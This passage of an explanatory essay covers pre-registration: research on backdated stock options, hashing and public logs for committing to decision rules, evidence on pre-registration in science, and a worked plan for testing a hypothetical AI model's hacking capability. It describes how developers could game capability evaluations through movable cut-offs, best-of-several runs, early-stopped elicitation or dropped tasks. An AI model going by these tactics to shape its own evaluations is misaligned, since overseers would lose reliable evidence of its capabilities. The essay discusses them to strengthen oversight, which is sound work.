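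Lie found the same pattern in the part of the returns that came from the wider market. Inside information might have let executives predict their own companies' share prices, but unless they could also forecast the whole market over a few weeks, someone must have chosen at least some of the dates afterwards. Lie cautioned that his method might be useless for identifying which companies were doing this. As in the hiring experiments, the bias was visible only across many decisions.

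A change in the law then provided a better test. Until August 2002, executives often did not have to report a grant until 45 days after the company's financial year ended. From 29 August 2002, they had to report it to the SEC within two business days. In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) compared grants at large companies before and after the change. The average fall in the 30 trading days before a grant shrank from 5.6 percent to 1.0 percent, and the average rise in the 30 days after it shrank from 3.7 percent to 1.0 percent.

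About a fifth of the grants under the new rule were still reported after the deadline. Heron and Lie found that the pattern was strongest among the grants that executives took longest to report.

| Time taken to report the grant | Grants | Abnormal return in the 30 trading days before | Abnormal return in the 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
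| Two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than three trading days | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The returns for the fastest group were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is hard to explain if executives were mainly predicting prices, since a good forecaster doesn't need to report late.

Executives who wanted to backdate had a reason to report late, so the comparison between fast and slow reporters does not show that a deadline stops them from backdating. The comparison over time is better evidence that the deadline had an effect. Scandals such as Enron's collapse may also have made companies more careful during the same period, but that would not explain why the pattern persisted among late reports.

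In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie (2009) later estimated how common the practice was. Without manipulation, shares should do worse after a grant than before it about half the time. If companies manipulate a fraction *p* of grants, and shares always do better after those, then the fraction of all grants followed by worse returns is *q* = (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* = 1 − 2*q*. For example, if shares did worse after 38.5 percent of grants, companies would have manipulated about 23 percent of them.

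That was their estimate for unscheduled grants at the market price before the two-day rule. After the rule, the estimate fell to 10 percent overall, with 7 percent for grants reported on time and 19.9 percent for late ones. They also estimated that 29 percent of the 7,774 companies in their sample had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive between 1996 and 2005.

These figures include other kinds of manipulation, such as "springloading", in which a company grants options shortly before it expects its share price to rise. The date on a springloaded grant is genuine, so faster reporting does little to prevent it. *Stock Option Grants*, a later study, found that some opportunistic timing of executives' grants continued after further disclosure rules in 2006.

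The equivalent of the reporting delay for AI developers is the time between an internal decision and the first record of it that the company cannot change. If a developer sets a limit in March and outsiders first see it in a system card in June, the developer has had three months to rewrite it.

### Fixing a document without publishing it

The simplest way to close that gap is to publish the rule immediately, and developers should usually do so. But some rules contain details that would help attackers, or test questions that could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. In those cases, a cryptographic commitment lets the developer fix the document's contents now and reveal them later.

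One way to prove when a record was made relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces strings of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it impractical to work out a file from its hash or to find two files that have the same hash.

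The developer publishes only the hash. When it later reveals the document, anyone can run the same calculation and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the developer has not changed the document at all since publishing the hash.

A hash alone does not keep a predictable document secret. If outsiders can guess everything in a rule except a limit between 0 and 100 percent, they can calculate the hashes of all 101 whole-number versions and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a salt, a long string of random characters, to the document before calculating the hash. Outsiders can't guess the salt, so they can't test their guesses about the rest. The developer must keep the salt safe, because without it nobody can check the document later.

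The choice of hash function matters too. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger prepared a dozen files that named different winners of the next year's US presidential election but all had the same hash. They published that hash and announced that they had predicted the winner, to show that the old hash function MD5 was no longer safe. A developer that wants to rely on its records for many years should therefore commit to them again with a newer function before the old one becomes weak.

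A matching hash shows that the document has not changed since the developer published the hash, but outsiders also need to know when that was. A timestamping service can provide the date. The developer sends it the hash, and the service adds the time and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the service never sees the document. But outsiders have to trust the service not to sign false dates and to keep its key safe.

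Public append-only logs reduce the need for trust. The operator adds new hashes to the log and regularly publishes a single hash that summarises all the entries so far. If the operator removed or altered an old entry, the summary would no longer match the copies that other people had kept. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 further hashes. Web browsers use logs like these to help detect fraudulent website certificates. An older method is to print the summary in a newspaper, since nobody can easily replace every copy. The timestamping company Surety began doing this in the *New York Times* in the 1990s.

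A dishonest operator could still show different versions of a log to different people. To catch this, independent organisations need to record the summaries and compare them.

### A release rule, step by step

For instance, the developer in the earlier hacking example wants to commit to its limit of 60 percent before it tests a new model, without revealing the tasks.

| Date | What the developer does | What outsiders can see |
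|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Writes a rule: if the model completes at least 60 percent of the 200 attached tasks, it will not release the model until it has added stronger safeguards. Adds a salt and calculates the hash | Nothing |
| 2 March | Enters the hash in a public log | A string of 64 characters and its date |
| 10 May | Runs the test, and the model completes 136 tasks, or 68 percent | Nothing |
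| 1 June | Publishes the result and the rule, and gives the tasks and the salt to an independent checker | The rule, the result and whether the checker found that the hash matched |

If the developer changed 60 to 75 in May, the checker would find that the hash no longer matched. The developer could still raise the limit, but it would have to declare the change as a deviation from its rule and explain why.

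In this example, the public relies on the checker because the tasks are secret. The developer could reduce this reliance by committing to the rule and the tasks separately. It could then reveal the rule to everyone and show the tasks only to the checker.

Timestamps can also protect honest staff. If the team behind the memo in the hacking example really had found the tasks too easy months earlier, a hash logged at the time would prove that the team's analysis came before the result.

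### Committing to several rules and revealing one

The main loophole is that a developer can make more than one commitment. Suppose it secretly writes three versions of the rule, with limits of 60, 70 and 80 percent, and logs a hash of each on 2 March. When the model scores 68 percent, the developer reveals only the version with a limit of 70. The hash matches, the date is genuine, and the model seems to have narrowly passed a demanding test.

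The trick removes most of the value of the commitment. Suppose the score was equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 80 percent. A single limit of 60 would have had an even chance of blocking the release, but a developer with a spare version that set the limit at 80 was almost certain to have a document that allowed it. Outsiders who see only the version with a limit of 70 can't tell whether the developer wrote others.

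People have used similar tricks without cryptography. During the 2014 football World Cup, an anonymous Twitter account appeared to have predicted details of the final, including who would score the winning goal. The owner had apparently posted many different predictions and deleted the wrong ones. Drug regulators call a related abuse "testing into compliance", in which a manufacturer keeps testing samples until one passes.

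Scientists face the same problem when they choose which studies to report, which is one reason for public registries of clinical trials. A developer could keep a numbered register of its commitments and be required to open every entry eventually. If outsiders can see that entries 14, 15 and 16 exist, but the developer opens only entry 15, they know two are missing.

The register would need a few rules beyond numbering, because a developer could keep a second register elsewhere or fill the first with hundreds of entries.

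- The developer names one register in advance, and a rule logged anywhere else does not count.
- Each entry states publicly which model and which decision it covers, even if the rest is secret.
- Only one rule can be in force for each decision, and a new version must give the number of the entry it replaces.
- Each entry has a date by which the developer must open it, including when it has cancelled the model.

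Under these rules, a developer that logged three limits for one release would reveal the problem the same day. It could still replace a limit of 60 with one of 70, but outsiders would see when it made the change and could later read both versions.

Someone also has to enforce the last rule. Cryptography can prove that an entry exists, but it can't make a developer open it, and the developer could always say it had lost the salt. The hedge rule suggests counting a missing record against whoever should have kept it. For example, if a developer never opened the relevant entry, outsiders could treat the release as having had no decision rule. If an entry is too dangerous to publish, the developer could open it to an independent checker instead.

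### What a genuine date leaves open

Even a perfect timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time, not that the developer wrote it before knowing the result. A developer could test a model privately in February, see a score of 68 percent and log a limit of 70 percent on 2 March. It could then rerun the test in May and present that as the official result. This resembles springloading, because the date is true but the person who chose it already knew something that others did not. To rule this out, outsiders would need evidence of when the developer first ran the test, or a test that the developer could not have run earlier.

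A timestamp also doesn't show that a document is complete. The safety team might log a careful analysis and leave out a colleague's objection or a failed test. The audit rules address this by requiring auditors to keep contrary evidence, but a file that omits it will still have a valid hash. Logging test results automatically would help, though staff could still run tests outside the logged system.

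A record's date does not prove that the writer was sincere, as the Justice Department's letter about the census illustrates. People who want a launch can also be unconsciously biased from the start and choose a lenient limit months before the test.

Finally, a timestamp can't show that anyone used the document. A record that executives received it before deciding would rule out the simplest kind of neglect, but they could still have read it in full and ignored it.

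## What has pre-registration achieved in science, and where has it failed?

Pre-registration means filing a dated plan of tests, measures and analysis, usually in a public registry, before seeing the results. Scientists have been asking one another to do this for about 25 years, and others have checked how often they keep to their plans. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for considering a trial for publication. Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s.

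### The choices that readers do not see

Suppose researchers test a useless drug and measure ten unrelated outcomes, such as blood pressure, sleep and memory. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5 percent of the time. The probability that all ten tests correctly find no effect is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The researchers therefore have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive, a result that seems to show an effect where there is none. If they publish only that outcome, readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5 percent.

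Flexible analysis causes the same problem less obviously. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) generated thousands of random datasets with no real effect, then analysed them as a researcher might if free to make some ordinary choices during the analysis.

| What the researcher is free to do | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| Add ten people to each group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
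| Choose between two related outcomes, or average them | 9.5% |
| Decide whether and how to adjust for participants' sex | 11.7% |
| Run three versions of the experiment and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| Do all of these | 60.7% |

They also used this kind of freedom in a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were on average almost a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. Every number in the report was true, even though a song can't change when someone was born.

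Simmons and colleagues blamed unclear standards and the wish for a significant result, rather than widespread cheating, and cited research on motivated reasoning. In about 30 papers that measured reaction times, for example, they found that researchers had used different rules for discarding responses as "too fast", including cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Each cut-off is defensible, so a researcher can try several and sincerely believe in the one that gives a significant result.

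### Did registration reduce the number of positive results?

If hidden choices produce false positives, registration should make positive results rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Researchers had registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 beforehand, and 17 of these (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers registered all 25 later trials before publication, and only two (8 percent) showed a benefit.

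Twelve of the 25 later trials did show a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin warned that their study could not establish the cause. They ruled out a change in the use of placebos, since about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many were probably under way before the registry opened. Registering them late could still have stopped researchers from swapping outcomes when they wrote up the results,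 but the comparison is weaker evidence about the value of committing before a trial begins.

Psychology has a stricter version of pre-registration called a Registered Report. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the study whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

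The figure of 96 percent is hard to believe. Researchers commonly design a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so even if they tested only true hypotheses, about a fifth of their studies should fail to detect the effect. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a similar problem in sports science.

But we can't credit the whole gap to the fixed plan. A Registered Report also stops journals from rejecting papers because their results are disappointing, and gives authors less reason to leave such results unpublished. Researchers may also choose the format to test ideas they doubt, such as an earlier finding they suspect is false.

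Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, and Scheel and colleagues compared researchers who had chosen different formats, so neither study randomly assigned researchers to register. A randomised test would need many research teams to agree to be randomly assigned to register or not, and then to publish all their results.

### Why reviewing the plan may matter

More recent comparisons suggest that it matters whether anyone examines the plan. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, an abstract for a 2025 congress on peer review, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The plans for the pre-registered studies were in ordinary registries, where nobody has to approve them. The two groups had about the same share of significant results and similar effect sizes, so van den Akker and colleagues concluded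 that pre-registration "did not appear to prevent P hacking" (trying analyses until one gives a significant result).

The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, averaging about 960 participants compared with 537 in the others. Writing a plan may make researchers think harder about how many people they need. Larger samples also detect more real effects, so a rise in true positives could have hidden some drop in false ones, although the similar effect sizes count against this.

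Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a much stricter registry at the University of Edinburgh for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. They then post the plan publicly, and the researchers can't alter or withdraw it once testing has started. In the registered studies, 16 of 100 hypotheses succeeded, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

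Watt helped found the registry, and the two authors coded the results themselves, so an independent repeat would be valuable. They also described all their analyses as exploratory.

Together with two earlier comparisons that *Preregistration in practice* (2023) summarises, the evidence looks like this:

| Studies compared | Did outsiders review the plans? | Positive results with registration | Positive results without |
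|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Registered Reports | Yes | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology, Edinburgh registry | Yes | 16% | 47% |
| Psychology, Toth and colleagues | Some | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz | Some | 64% | 79% |
| Sports science, Bennett and colleagues | Not stated | 45% | 56% |
| Psychology, van den Akker and colleagues | No | About 68% | About 68% |

The gaps are largest where someone reviewed the plans. This suggests that review matters, but the comparisons cover different subjects and count successes in different ways. The Edinburgh registry, unlike a journal offering Registered Reports, does not promise publication, so review of the plan is a more likely explanation for its low success rate. However, researchers who submit to such a demanding registry may also be more careful in other ways.

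### Switched outcomes, and what the journals said

Pre-registration can only limit researchers if they keep to the plan or admit that they changed it. One way to depart from the plan is outcome switching, which means replacing the outcome a trial was meant to measure with another. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which researchers register the average change in patients' blood sugar as their main outcome, but then report the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a target. Both outcomes sound reasonable, and few readers would notice the switch.

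*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans made before each trial. It found unexplained discrepancies in 58 of them and wrote to the journal about each one. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying that they were new.

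The figure of 58 probably overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter. The 24 percent of main outcomes that researchers left out or demoted are more worrying, because doctors rely on main outcomes to decide whether a treatment works.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, although *The New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on main outcomes, reporting 27 of 28 correctly.

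The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since researchers sometimes learn that their original outcome was a poor one. This is a fair point, and the reporting standard that Goldacre and colleagues applied allows for it. Researchers can change an outcome as long as they disclose and explain the change, and the complaint was about undisclosed changes.

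Other answers were weaker. Two journals said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but the papers included several unplanned ones. *The New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues, who knew what to look for, between one and seven hours per trial.

The problem extends beyond those journals and is not fading quickly. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked more than 6,000 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that between 29 and 37 percent of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome, although some of those researchers may have disclosed the change. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues for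 a 2025 congress, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them in advance, and 24 of those 69 papers differed from the registry on a main outcome. Only 37 of the 130 trials, or 28 percent, both had a plan registered in time and reported the main outcomes without a substantial change.

These changes do not always make the treatment look better. In a sample of gastroenterology trials, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found that 32 of 56 discrepancies favoured a significant result. Some of the others may have been careless mistakes, or sensible changes that nobody thought to mention.

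### Deviations in psychology, and plans too vague to break

Psychologists first encouraged pre-registration with a badge. The journal *Psychological Science* put it on papers whose studies were pre-registered, but nobody reviewed the plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked the first papers to earn the badge, published between 2015 and 2017, and could compare 27 studies with their plans. Two had followed the plan completely, one had disclosed every deviation, and the other 24 each had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed.

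Many deviations were small, and disclosing them would have taken very little effort. One team explained that it had planned to test 80 children but recruited an 81st by mistake. But 12 of the 27 studies contained undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 contained undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis. Simmons and colleagues had warned about these kinds of choices.

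Claesen and colleagues started with 38 plans but had to set aside 11. They could not tell which document was the final plan for four, and the other seven lacked basic details, such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. When a plan was loose but compatible with the paper, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt and recorded no deviation. This was fair to the authors, but it let a researcher get a clean record by writing a plan too vague to deviate from.

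Vague plans are common elsewhere. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole et al., 2024) found that plans generally lacked specifics about the design and analysis, and that only 28 percent of the papers examined followed their plans closely. In the sports science study, 134 pre-registered papers stated a hypothesis, but the original plans for 93 of them contained a different hypothesis or none.

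Bennett and colleagues' own paper shows that disclosing deviations need not be difficult. They had planned to compare four tiers of journals but found too few papers in the lowest tier, so they merged it with the one above. They reported the change under a separate heading and also published the original analysis, so readers can see what changed, why, and whether it affected the answer.

### Why so few people check

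A plan can influence researchers who expect someone to read it, but often nobody does. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a third of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Syed reached a similar conclusion about a different group of journals in *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* (2025).

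This gap affected a prominent paper on rigorous methods. In 2023 a group of psychologists reported that practices such as pre-registration had made their findings highly replicable. Critics could not find the plan for the paper's main analysis. Collins concluded in *The preregistration halo* that the reviewers had not bothered to check whether the analysis matched the registration. After investigating, the journal retracted the paper in 2024.

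An obvious remedy is to give reviewers the registered plan, one of the few ideas that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022), 13 medical journals began sending reviewers a summary of the registry entry, each starting at a randomly chosen time. The main outcome matched a clearly registered one in 40 of 105 papers (38 percent) before the change and 27 of 68 (40 percent) afterwards.

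The margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate benefit. The reviewers also did not know that a study was taking place, and many may have treated the summary as just another attachment. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that people will compare two documents simply because they have both.

Software could make the comparison much quicker. With RegCheck, Cummins and colleagues' tool, a user chooses which points to compare, such as the sample size or main outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper, and a language model judges whether they differ. RegCheck also shows the original wording so that the user can check the judgment. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool, and they leave it to experts to decide whether a deviation matters. In their invented trial, for example, the tool flags a sample of 212 patients instead of the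 planned 300, but the researchers had stopped early because recruitment was slow, which may be a good reason.

### Hiding the answer instead of fixing the plan

Pre-registration requires researchers to foresee their choices before they have any data, which is difficult. Blind analysis lets them work with the data but hides the answer. Someone outside the team disguises the data, for instance by shuffling the labels that show which patients took a drug, or by adding a secret number to every measurement. The analysts can then look for faulty readings and choose their statistical methods without knowing which choices would help their hypothesis. Once they have made these choices, the outsider reveals the real data, and they run the analysis and report the result.

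Physicists have used versions of pre-registration for decades. At Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, a team measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. To calculate the result, they needed the exact frequency of a clock, which two people outside the team had set and kept secret. The team learned the frequency in 2021, only after agreeing that the analysis was finished.

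In 2023 Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers published an experiment in which they asked 120 research teams to answer the same questions from the same data about religion and well-being. About half the teams pre-registered their analysis, and the others developed theirs on disguised data. The teams with disguised data deviated from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time. The experiment did not show which teams were more likely to be right, but it suggests that people keep to a method more easily if they have already tried it on something like the real data.

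Blind analysis resembles Ebersole's day-care experiment, where people who judged the research methods before learning the results were less biased. Its main weakness is that some results are hard to hide. If a drug turns patients' skin orange, anyone who reads the medical notes can tell who took it, even if the labels are shuffled. Blind analysis also depends on an outsider keeping the secret, and it doesn't stop a team from abandoning a study once the answer disappoints them.

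### Can a fixed plan rescue a bad test?

The most fundamental criticism is that pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only if it follows closely from a good theory. Better statistical discipline adds little if the link between theory and test is weak. They also see no reason to expect that writing a plan will produce better theories.

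For example, a researcher who believed that head size measures intelligence could register a detailed plan, follow it perfectly and learn nothing about intelligence. The company described earlier, which holds back any model that fails an irrelevant quiz, has the same problem.

The parapsychology results support this criticism. If psychic abilities do not exist, and researchers ran and reported their tests properly, about 5 percent of hypotheses should succeed by chance. In the strict registry, 16 percent did, with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 25 percent. Wiseman and Watt mention possible explanations that a pre-registered plan would not prevent, such as participants picking up clues by ordinary means. They also note that some registered studies have not reported results.

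The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, which takes its title from an early draft of the critics' paper. He agreed with almost all of their main arguments, but pointed out that theories rarely dictate a single analysis in practice, and that even astrophysicists need "a firewall between the analyst and the data". On this view, registration guards against bias while researchers work with imperfect theories.

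Two of the critics, Donkin and Szollosi, replied in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that they had meant only that pre-registration is not a sign of good science. They thought scientists should reward good arguments and theories rather than any particular method. This is a strong objection to badges for pre-registration, especially since Claesen and colleagues found that almost all of the first badge-holders whose work they could check had deviated from their plans without fully disclosing it.

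This objection is weaker against registration itself, because a dated plan makes flexibility visible. Goldacre and colleagues could identify switched outcomes only because earlier documents existed. Critics can use a plan to check which measure the researchers chose and whether they chose it before the results came in, though not whether the measure is any good. Lakens (2024) also argues that researchers can have a logical reason to pre-register even without evidence of its effects.

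Some work does not suit a detailed plan. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* describes building a computational model of the mind through repeated trial and revision. The researcher has no analysis plan to register at the start, and inventing one would be pointless. Researchers can instead label such work exploratory, record what they tried, and register a plan when they come to run a later test.

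### What makes a plan worth having

Most obviously, a plan must be specific. A good check is whether a stranger with the plan and the data could run the analysis without asking the researchers anything, and could say beforehand which results would count as a failure. "We will measure whether patients improve" is too vague to pass, while "the average change in blood sugar after 24 weeks" comes much closer.

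Authors are poor judges of whether their own plans are specific enough, because they know what they meant. This is a good reason to have an outsider review the plan while it can still change. The evidence for outside review is indirect, since nobody has randomly assigned plans to be reviewed or not, but the strict Edinburgh registry had to send almost every submission back for revision. An outsider can also object to a poor measure, which partly answers the criticism from Szollosi and colleagues.

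Someone also has to compare the finished report with the plan, though the only randomised trial of a way to encourage this found no benefit, and journals did not publish most of Goldacre and colleagues' letters. But the reviewers in the trial had no duty to make the comparison, and the letter-writers had no power over the journals. A much stronger approach would be for an editor to assign the comparison to a named person and refuse to publish until the authors had explained each deviation.

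## How would a test for dangerous capabilities be pre-registered?

To pre-register a test for a dangerous capability, a developer has to decide, before running the test, how it would respond to each possible result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from companies, governments and research groups. Under this standard, developers would state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a capability, whether they chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a pre-registration procedure for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators register their goals, methods and analysis, either publicly or with a trusted outsider, and explain every deviation in a final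 report.

### Choosing a test for one threat

Suppose a developer is about to test a model called Kestrel. The developer worries that criminals with no hacking experience could use the model to break into hospital networks, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. It sets the capability threshold at the point where Kestrel, with only a short instruction from such a person, could take control of the records system in a hospital with ordinary defences.

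Nobody can try this on real hospitals, so the developer needs a substitute. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes some common approaches. Developers can compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, but this is little help if the new model is clearly stronger. They can test a single skill that experts regard as the main obstacle to an attack. Or they can simulate a large part of the attack, which costs more but relies less on the experts having identified the right obstacle. Kestrel's developer chooses a simulation and pays a security firm to build 20 mock hospital networks, each with a records system to capture.

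A low score is reassuring only if a model that does poorly in the mock networks would also do poorly in real ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should state and defend assumptions like this one. This assumption would be false if Kestrel could succeed with a method that the test leaves out. For example, Kestrel might be poor at attacking software but very good at persuading a receptionist to reveal a password. The developer therefore adds a second test, in which volunteers playing hospital staff receive messages from either Kestrel or a professional security tester. Kestrel fails this test if it obtains at least as many passwords as the professional.

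### Fixing the model version and the effort

The developer also has to specify which version of Kestrel it will test. A model that refuses to hack may look incapable, but a criminal who gets round the refusals could use its full ability. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend testing models with and without safeguards, and found that companies rarely did so. For instance, Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities covered only the version with safeguards. To decide whether Kestrel has reached the threshold, its developer will test a version that does not refuse, and will test the safeguards separately.

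The amount of elicitation needs to be fixed in advance, because a team that hopes for a low score could otherwise stop early. Under the plan, three engineers spend four weeks improving Kestrel's instructions and tools on ten practice networks that are not in the official test. They continue for the full four weeks whatever scores they see. In the official test, Kestrel gets five attempts at each network, and one success counts as solving it.

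The number of attempts allowed can change the result. A model with a 30 percent chance of success at each independent attempt has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five. Allowing five is reasonable for this threat because criminals can keep trying.

The format of a test can also change what it seems to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI used for its o3 model. OpenAI's version required one correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, so o3 seemed no better. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

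The makers published their advice to use the harder version only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't have ignored that advice. But a developer with both sets of results could choose the more reassuring set and give a respectable reason for the choice.

### How much a movable cut-off matters

The developer's experts estimate that a model exactly at the capability threshold would solve 60 percent of the network tasks on average. The developer first considers ruling out the danger if Kestrel solves 10 or fewer of the 20 tasks.

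A model at the threshold could still get a low score by chance. The probability that it solves exactly *k* tasks is C(20, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20. Adding the probabilities for every score from 0 to 10 shows that a developer who follows the rule will still clear a dangerous model at the threshold about 24 percent of the time.

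If the developer is willing to raise the cut-off from 10 to 12 after seeing the score, the risk of clearing the model more than doubles, from 24.5 percent to about 58 percent. If it instead keeps the cut-off at 10 but runs three independent tests and accepts the most favourable result, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.245)³, or about 57 percent.

The plan also has to avoid blocking models that are not dangerous, so the table includes a weaker model that solves 40 percent of the tasks on average.

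| Rule for clearing the model | Chance of clearing a model at the threshold | Chance of clearing the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer of 20 tasks | 24% | 87% |
| Cut-off raised to 12 after seeing the score | 58% | 98% |
| Lowest of three scores is 10 or fewer | 57% | Over 99% |
| Highest of three scores is 10 or fewer | 1% | 66% |
| 7 or fewer of 20 tasks | 2% | 42% |
| 50 or fewer of 100 tasks | 3% | 98% |

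Lowering the cut-off to 7 catches nearly all dangerous models, but it also blocks most of the weaker ones. Using 100 tasks reduces both kinds of mistake, though it costs much more. These figures assume that success on one task is independent of success on another. If many of the mock networks share the same flaw, adding more will provide less information than the table suggests.

### What each result leads to

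The developer can limit the cost by running the extra tasks only when the first 20 leave the answer unclear. The developer's decision rule for the network test is as follows.

| Result | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer of 20 | Kestrel is below the threshold | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 8 to 12 of 20 | Unclear | Run 80 reserve tasks, and clear Kestrel only if it solves 50 or fewer of all 100 |
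| 13 or more of 20 | Treat Kestrel as over the threshold | No release until stronger safeguards have passed their own test |

If Kestrel solves more than 50 of the 100 tasks, the developer treats it as over the threshold. This rule would clear a model at the threshold less than 5 percent of the time, and the weaker model at least 96 percent of the time. The developer can safely run more tests because it decided in advance when to run them and counts every result, whereas a developer that takes the best of three results discards the worse ones.

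The two tests might also disagree. If Kestrel fails the persuasion test, the developer treats it as over the threshold whatever its network score, so nobody can decide afterwards that persuasion matters less. A plan can be more flexible than this and still be fixed in advance. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer moves its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, and shares those conditions with government testing bodies beforehand.

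The plan also needs a rule for faulty tasks. Suppose Kestrel solves 12 of the 20 tasks, and staff then discover that four of those 12 were unrealistically easy. If they remove these four, Kestrel's score falls from 60 percent to 50 percent (8 of 16), which would satisfy a cut-off of 50 percent. All four faults may be real, but if nobody checked the eight tasks that Kestrel failed, staff could have missed a software bug that stopped it from solving some of them. The plan therefore has outside reviewers check all 20 tasks without knowing which ones Kestrel solved. The developer replaces up to three faulty tasks from a reserve list. If there are more than three, it discards the whole test and cannot use it to clear the model.

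The head of safety applies the rule and cannot change it. The chief executive can still release a model that the rule blocks, but only by publishing a separate decision in which they acknowledge overriding the rule and give their reasons.

The developer may amend the plan before the official test starts if it logs each change with a date and a reason. If it amends the plan later, it must report the result under both the original and the amended rule. McCaslin and colleagues also allow developers to change their interpretation after pre-registering it, as long as they acknowledge the change.

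*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows that pre-registration is practical, although it studies how AI agents behave in simulated economies rather than a dangerous capability. The researchers fixed a decision rule with three possible verdicts, including one for inconclusive results that required them to name the obstacle. They published three amendments, each before the runs it applied to. One was needed because a model's provider did not accept a planned setting. Another addressed faults in the procedure and led to a partial repeat, so it came before the repeat but apparently not before the original runs. Readers can take that into account because the order is public.

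### What developers have published

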